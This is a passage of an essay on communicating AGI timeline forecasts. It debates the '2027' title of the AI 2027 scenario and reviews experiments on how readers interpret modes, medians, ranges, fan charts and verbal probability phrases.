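The August update also estimated that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. If that ratio stayed constant from publication onwards, the events the scenario describes for the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. That is a strong assumption, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.

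### The case for the title

A detailed story needs dates. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones give people something to disagree with and build on. AI 2027 also aimed to reach readers who wouldn't finish an abstract argument. These are good reasons to put a year in the scenario, but they don't show that it had to be in the title.

The year 2027 probably passed Lifland's test, which is that a mode should be disclosed and lie between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. In the launch post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", which means he saw about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. A lognormal curve with Lifland's median and 10th percentile from April 2025 gives a similar figure, a 19% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of March 2027, which is roughly when AI takes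 over coding in the story.

Alexander's description and his statement that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year can both be true. In a right-skewed forecast, the most likely year can also be an unusually fast one, as it is in the running example. Readers can't tell that from the phrase "best guess".

Some supporters of the title wanted to warn people about an early arrival. One commenter argued that it is prudent to publicize a serious risk that could come much sooner than people expect, even if the chance is below 50%. If a forecast that is a year too late does four times as much harm as one that is a year too early, then by the rule for uneven costs, the right date to plan for is the one with a 20% chance of arrival by then. Some governments may be in that position. But the title doesn't give a probability, so readers can't tell whether the year is a warning that arrival could come that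 early or a forecast that it will.

### The case against it

Readers tend to treat a year in a title as a prediction. One commenter who had seen Kokotajlo's median asked why the story wasn't called "AI 2031". Newspaper coverage is stronger evidence, since at least three publications implied that the authors had been confident, despite the footnote and Alexander's post. People who read a news article about the scenario see its title but not its footnotes.

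Lifland accepts that AI 2027 perhaps should have stated its authors' later medians more prominently, but he thinks doing so could have made it less credible to readers who aren't used to forecasts with many caveats. He told AXRP that AI 2027 has two endings partly because a single one might have made the forecast look more confident than it was. But AI takes over coding in early 2027 in both endings, so the second one doesn't convey any uncertainty about that date.

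Another commenter suggested setting the story in 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. Even if the authors had used Kokotajlo's median and called the story "AI 2028", by January 2026 newspapers could still have reported a delay of two and a half years. A later title would have reduced the confusion, but the authors would still have needed to publish their modes and medians side by side.

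The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had received the full draft and its supporting research, dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. His criticism would also apply to a story set in 2031, so neither explaining that 2027 was a mode nor labeling the year better would answer it. Lifland, who defends the overall course of events as plausible, disagrees with Marcus about how AI will develop.

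Others worry about what will happen if 2027 is uneventful. A writer on AI risk whom the team had consulted early in the project said the title sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains, to the detriment of more cooperative people in the field. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if the writer had objected before publication. In the team's survey to choose the name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He now thinks only the third would have been better than the final title. Another commenter pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence looks like, so that title would have been misleading in a different way.

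Kokotajlo and his coauthors had reason to expect this problem. His median of 2028 meant that he gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

### What depends on the next few years

If 2027 passes fairly quietly and AGI arrives in 2029, the title "AI 2027" might lead people to dismiss the warning shortly before it comes true, whereas "AI 2029" would have looked impressive. One commenter overlooked this possibility in arguing that the choice of year would hardly matter. The commenter reasoned that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody considers it a normal technology, people won't hold the title against the authors, and if it hasn't, "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

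How much the title harms the authors therefore depends on what happens in 2027 and soon after. The claim that it will discredit other people who warn about AI also depends on those events, and it holds only if readers blame a whole field for one group's date. The benefit of an early warning is also uncertain, because it depends on whether governments and companies prepare sooner because of it and whether they need the extra time.

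The year AGI arrives won't show whether 2027 was the most likely year as of April 2025. Arrival in 2027 would also be consistent with a forecast that peaked in 2029, and Kokotajlo's curve may still have peaked in 2027, as he said, even if AGI arrives in 2030.

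## What do readers take from a number, a range or a chart?

Many people who came across *AI 2027* saw a year but not the footnote that called it a mode. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested how people interpret such a number in an inflation forecast. They showed made-up forecasts in several formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including financial journalists and central bank staff. Participants could earn a bonus for correct answers.

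One format was a plain line through the most likely outcomes, with no information about uncertainty. When asked how much uncertainty this chart showed, half of the public respondents correctly said they couldn't tell, and the other half thought it showed little. More than three-quarters of the public respondents also gave a specific probability that inflation would land in a given range, although the chart didn't support one. Nearly all the experts recognized that they didn't have enough information.

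The table gives estimates for all six formats. Participants rated how easy each chart was to understand on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

| Format | Ease, public | Public who read the most likely value correctly | Public who gave the right probability for a range | Experts who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.2 | 80% | not possible | not possible |
| Fan chart with 70% and 90% bands | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 80% |
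| Line with a 99% range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dots for nine forecasters' predictions | 4.2 | 78% | not possible | not possible |
| Box-and-whisker plot (50% and 99%) | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer with printed probabilities | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 65% |

People found the central number about equally well in every format, so adding the uncertainty didn't hide it. The fan chart was the second easiest to understand, and readers got more probabilities right with it than with any other format. Still, half of the public answered wrongly, even though a caption explained the shaded areas. The figures for the 99% range somewhat understate how well people understood it, because McMahon and colleagues considered some of the answers counted as wrong understandable.

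Many people misread the dots. Each dot was one forecaster's most likely outcome, so the chart showed how much the forecasters disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. A chart of several AI researchers' median dates for AGI could easily be misread in the same way. If ten researchers all had the beliefs in the running example, their medians would all be at 4 years, and a reader might conclude that the date was almost certain.

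### How people fill in a range

Readers who see a range without a chart have to guess how likely the values inside it are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of these guesses. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants saw a range for a quantity such as a temperature and said whether all the values were equally likely, the central ones were more likely, or the extreme ones were more likely.

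When people saw a range without further clues, they split fairly evenly between thinking the central values were more likely and thinking all the values were equally likely. A small percentage thought the extremes were more likely. People who were better with numbers were more likely to favour the central values. When the range came with a best estimate and a confidence level, fewer people thought that the values were equally likely or that the extremes were more likely. Simple graphs also brought people's answers closer together.

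None of the three answer options was skewed, so the task couldn't show whether anyone imagined a skewed distribution. The two common answers, that the probability is spread evenly or that it is concentrated in the middle, lead to the same mistake when a forecast is skewed. In the running example, the 80% interval is 1.1 to 14.4 years. Readers who imagine either shape will put the even-odds date at the midpoint, 7.8 years, but the forecaster gives a 75% chance of arrival by then.

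In theory, marking the median corrects most of this error. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of arrival within two years at 24% and publishes an interval that leaves out 10% at each end. A reader who knows this about the interval and spreads the other 80% evenly over it will put the chance at 15%. If the forecaster also marks the median at 4 years, the reader can spread 40% evenly over each side of the interval, which gives 22%.

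Readers may not use a marked value this way. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research, describes an experiment by Johnson and Slovic with a lopsided range. Respondents read that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to 1 person in a million, but that the real figure might be anywhere from zero to 10. About half thought the highest number was correct.

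This was a convenience sample, and it isn't clear how the result would apply to dates. In the cancer example, the highest number was also the worst outcome. If people chose it because it was the highest, they would choose the latest date in a range for AGI, but if they chose it because it was the worst, those who fear AGI would choose the earliest.

*Seeing what you want to see* found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews also influenced which values in a range they thought likely. Numerical skill and reasoning ability didn't explain the effect, but it weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A forecast of "between 1 and 14 years" can therefore suggest a date near the late end to someone who hopes AGI is far off and near the early end to someone who wants urgent action. Stating the median leaves less room for either reading.

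### How wide should the range be?

The share of probability in a range also matters. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) showed psychology students the average yearly rainfall in four fictitious towns, along with a range for each town and the chance that a year's rainfall would fall inside it. The ranges differed in width and probability, but all fitted the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 6 inches. The students quickly estimated the chances that next year's total would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The correct answers were about 38%, 68% and 86%.

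Rinne and Mazzocco analysed the answers of 194 students. The students were fairly accurate when they had seen the 60% or 75% range, but they put too little probability near the average when they had seen the 90% or 95% range. The researchers also checked whether each student's three estimates best fitted a bell curve, a flat distribution or a curve with a sharper peak.

| Range shown | Width around the average | Bell curve | Flat | Sharper peak |
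|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 inches either side | 79 students | 32 students | 83 students |
| 75% | 7 inches either side | 78 students | 48 students | 68 students |
| 90% | 10 inches either side | 54 students | 85 students | 55 students |
| 95% | 12 inches either side | 38 students | 94 students | 62 students |

The classification is noisy because it rests on only three estimates per student, but the shift towards flat distributions is large. The wide ranges misled the students who scored highest on a maths test about twice as much as the other students.

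On a bell curve, a wide range includes long stretches of unlikely outcomes, and readers seem to treat those outcomes as if they were nearly as likely as the ones in the middle. Skew should make this error worse. In the running example, the stretch from 8 to 14.4 years takes up almost half the width of the 80% interval but holds only 14% of the probability.

A narrower range leaves out most of that tail. The 25th and 75th percentiles of the running example are 2.0 and 7.9 years. The chance of arrival by their midpoint, 4.9 years, is 58%, much closer to even odds than the 75% at the midpoint of the 80% interval. But this range also leaves out half of the outcomes, including the early ones that a planner may care about most.

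### Do fan charts teach people how uncertain a forecast is?

In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues showed a representative sample of the British public 12 years of inflation figures and a central bank's past forecasts, then asked them to predict inflation for the next three years. Participants next saw the bank's forecast for those years, an outcome that differed from it, and an updated forecast, and could revise their predictions after each. Everyone did this twice, once with a plain line and once with a fan chart covering either 70% or 90% of outcomes. This produced about 1,600 observations.

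Participants also gave a range that they were almost certain would contain the true value. Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the middle half of past inflation rates. A range that narrow would have missed at least about half of the past outcomes. The typical range was about 1 point wide, but a 95% range would be 3.6 points wide if inflation followed a bell curve with the same middle half.

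The 90% fan chart widened people's ranges by about 0.12 points compared with the plain line, while the 70% fan chart had no clear effect at first. The wider ranges corrected only a small part of people's overconfidence. The payment rules may explain some of that overconfidence, because participants earned more for narrower ranges that still contained the outcome. They don't explain the fan chart's effect, because the same rules applied with both formats.

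This result is compatible with Rinne and Mazzocco's finding that wide ranges misled people, because the wide range made people imagine more spread in both experiments. The rainfall students imagined too much because they had to work out a whole distribution from the range. The participants in the inflation study began with far too little spread, so imagining more helped them.

Neither experiment shows how people read skew. Taylor, who cites the inflation study, praises fan charts partly because they can show asymmetric risks, but McMahon and colleagues left those risks to future research. Even if readers can see the skew, the institution still has to decide how much to draw. Millard (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, supports fan charts based on past errors but argues there is no convincing way to set their skew.

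### What happens after a forecast misses?

A forecaster may worry, with some evidence, that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore the forecast. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, ran a laboratory economy in which participants' expectations influenced inflation. Precise projections steered those expectations better than projections that showed a distribution, and reduced disagreement among participants.

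McMahon and colleagues found the same effect, but it was tiny. People who saw the bank's first forecast for the coming years as a fan chart then made forecasts that were on average 0.03 percentage points further from it than those of people who saw it as a plain line.

The miss had a much larger effect. Before people saw the bank's forecast for the coming years, 65% of their predictions for the final year were within half a point of the best possible forecast. The share rose to 90% after they saw it, fell back to 65% after the miss, and recovered to only 84% after the bank updated its forecast.

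When a large miss moved inflation away from where the bank expected it to end up, people who had seen the fan chart stayed 0.12 points closer to the best forecast than those who had seen the line. They stayed 0.25 points closer if the miss was also upwards. McMahon and colleagues compare this effect to insurance.

The fan chart helps only after damaging misses. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, its advantage was 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and smaller than its 0.03-point disadvantage beforehand. McMahon and colleagues also write that the benefit persisted after the bank updated its forecast, but their estimates for that stage aren't statistically significant.

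A forecaster who publishes only the mode of a skewed distribution should expect misses, mostly in the same direction. McMahon and Rholes's *Building Central Bank Credibility* found, in an experiment with paid participants, that people give too much weight to a forecaster's latest results, especially after poor ones. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, a recent missed date could outweigh several earlier successes.

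How people react to a missed inflation forecast is only a rough guide to how they react to a false alarm. McMahon and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, so participants had a reason to keep using the bank's forecasts. A reader who has seen a predicted year for AGI pass can ignore later forecasts, and McMahon and colleagues acknowledge that people may disengage outside the laboratory. The experiment also doesn't show whether people would ignore a later warning that called for disruptive action, such as an evacuation order.

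Forecasters can admit uncertainty without losing much credibility. McMahon and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that doing so can increase trust in institutions. In *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, Galvão and Mitchell used two waves of a randomized online experiment to test several ways of describing the uncertainty in official figures for British economic output. Most people already knew that the figures were uncertain, and describing the uncertainty improved their understanding.

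### Ord's case against naming a year

Ord's claim that people hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years" is his own judgement, not an experimental result. The inflation study gives it some support, since half of the participants from the public saw little uncertainty in a plain line and most gave ranges that were too narrow. But nobody in that study had to interpret a date, and Ord's exact range is still a guess.

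Forecasters who name a year mean it as a median, but Ord adds in his essay for Forethought that most people treat it as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss the forecaster's whole community, which Ord expects to happen to some extent in 2027.

Ord also thinks single dates can make people seem to disagree when they don't. People who are excited or alarmed about AI stress that it could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously even if it isn't the most likely outcome. More cautious people stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord's distribution supports both statements, so two people who share it could argue without noticing that they agree.

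Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a smart policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has no idea when AGI will arrive, and that it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord thinks this conclusion understates the information in the distribution but is still a much better summary than "4 years".

Officials may respond to such a summary by picking whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find no eruption credible. Research on motivated readings of ranges suggests that Ord is right to worry. A forecaster who says "we don't know" should therefore also say how likely the early dates are.

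A reader of the essay replied that distributions are too hard for most people. He said he couldn't explain one to most of his friends without spending a lot of time on it. When he told people that AGI could well come between 2030 and 2040, they seemed to find this vague and unhelpful. Ord acknowledged that he didn't yet know the best way to communicate a forecast, but thought that many audiences appreciate honesty about uncertainty. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

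Another reader proposed giving the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. American colleges already publish the range for the middle half of their students' admission test scores, and families seem to manage with that. The first reader thought a third number would confuse more than 90% of people, and the two settled on the 25th and 75th percentiles alone.

The evidence only partly supports the objection that distributions are too hard to understand. The public found fan charts harder than a plain line, but rated them slightly above the middle of the scale, and half could read a probability from them. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, controlled exactly what information people saw and found that their intuitions about distributions can be highly accurate. But numbers you have just seen are easier to understand than a forecast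 of something that has never happened, so this doesn't settle whether people would understand distributions in AGI forecasts.

The complaint about vagueness applies more to "between 2030 and 2040" than to uncertainty in general. That phrase gives no probabilities, so a listener can't tell whether the speaker is almost sure of the range or thinks it has a 50% chance of being right. "A one-in-four chance by 2030 and a three-in-four chance by 2040" expresses just as much uncertainty, but people can check and dispute it.

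### One forecast in six formats

The table shows the running example in six formats based on these arguments and experiments. It uses the version of the forecast with a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, to test whether readers can detect that chance. The last column gives the forecaster's probability that the milestone will not have arrived by the latest date in the statement, which matters if readers treat that date as a deadline.

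| Format | Statement | Can readers recover the direction of the skew? | What can they infer about "never"? | Chance that the latest date passes without the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode alone | "Most likely in 1.5 years" | No | Nothing | 86% |
| Median alone | "Even odds within 4.6 years" | No | Below 50% | 50% |
| Median with 80% interval | "Even odds within 4.6 years, with an 80% interval from 1.2 years to no finite date" | Yes | At least 10%, if "no finite date" is meant literally | 50% |
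| 25th and 75th percentiles | "A 25% chance within 2.2 years and a 75% chance within 10.5" | Only with extra reasoning | At most 25% | 25% |
| Probabilities by fixed dates | "22% within 2 years, 53% within 5, 74% within 10 and 85% within 20" | Yes | At most 15%, or exactly 10% if the forecaster adds it | 15% |
| Verbal sentence | "It can't be ruled out within 2 years and will probably happen within 10" | No | Below 50%, if "probably" means more likely than not | 26% |

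**The mode alone** is the riskiest format. The mode would still be 1.5 years if the chance of "never" were 90%, so readers learn nothing from it about whether the milestone will ever arrive. If they treat it as a deadline, they will probably conclude that the forecaster was wrong. The label "most likely" doesn't solve this. In the inflation study, the text beside the plain line described it as showing the outcomes with the highest chance, and half of the public still saw little uncertainty.

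**The median alone** gives readers an exact probability if the forecaster says "even odds". If the forecaster says only "4.6 years", readers can't tell whether the number is a median, a mode or a mean. Either way, they can't tell how far the outcome might be from the median or which side has the longer tail.

**The median with an 80% interval** shows the skew if readers compare the distances on either side of the median, because the interval extends 3.4 years below it and has no upper end. Dieckmann and colleagues found that a best estimate makes people more likely to imagine a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is the wrong shape here. The missing upper end reveals the chance of "never" only because that chance is so high. If that chance were 5%, the interval would end at 20 years, and readers would see no sign that the milestone might never arrive.

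**The 25th and 75th percentiles** are the simplest way to give two probabilities. Rinne and Mazzocco's results favour narrower ranges, although all the ranges they tested were symmetric and held at least 60% of the probability. To find the skew, readers have to notice that the earliest quarter of the probability falls within the next 2.2 years. A symmetric forecast with these percentiles would rule out arrival after 12.7 years. Readers who think a longer wait is possible can infer that the late tail is longer, but few are likely to do this calculation.

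**Probabilities by fixed dates** require the least guesswork. Readers can see the chance of arrival fall from an average of 11 percentage points a year over the first two years to 10 over the next three, 4 over the following five and 1 over the last ten. The format also helps with the false disagreements that worry Ord, because forecasters with the same beliefs will publish the same percentages if they use the same dates.

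But the forecaster's choice of dates can mislead. Reporting only the chances within 2 and 5 years hides the long tail. Even the full statement leaves 15% unexplained, and readers can't tell how much of it is a late arrival and how much is "never". Adding "and a 10% chance that it never happens" solves this. The inflation study supports giving people probabilities to read, but it tested them in charts, not in a list of dates.

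**The verbal sentence** is the easiest to say aloud, and a forecaster can use it to warn of an early arrival without promising one. But it also fits very different forecasts. For example, a forecaster could use the same sentence for a symmetric bell curve centred on 7 years with a standard deviation of 3 years, which gives a 5% chance of arrival within 2 years and an 84% chance within 10.

People also disagree about what the words mean. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a 24-country study of how lay readers interpret phrases such as "likely" and "very unlikely" in the IPCC's climate reports. They took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. If readers do the same with "probably within 10 years", they will take it to mean less than the forecaster's 74% and expect a later arrival. "Can't be ruled out" is even vaguer, since it fits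 a 1% chance as well as a 22% chance.

According to *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, earlier research found that people read a probability phrase as a higher probability when it refers to a severe outcome. The same phrase could therefore suggest a higher probability in a warning about AI taking over the world than in a forecast about office software. The research also found that people interpreted such phrases better when numbers appeared next to them. In the running example, that would mean writing "it can't be ruled out within 2 years (22%) and will probably happen within 10 (74%)".
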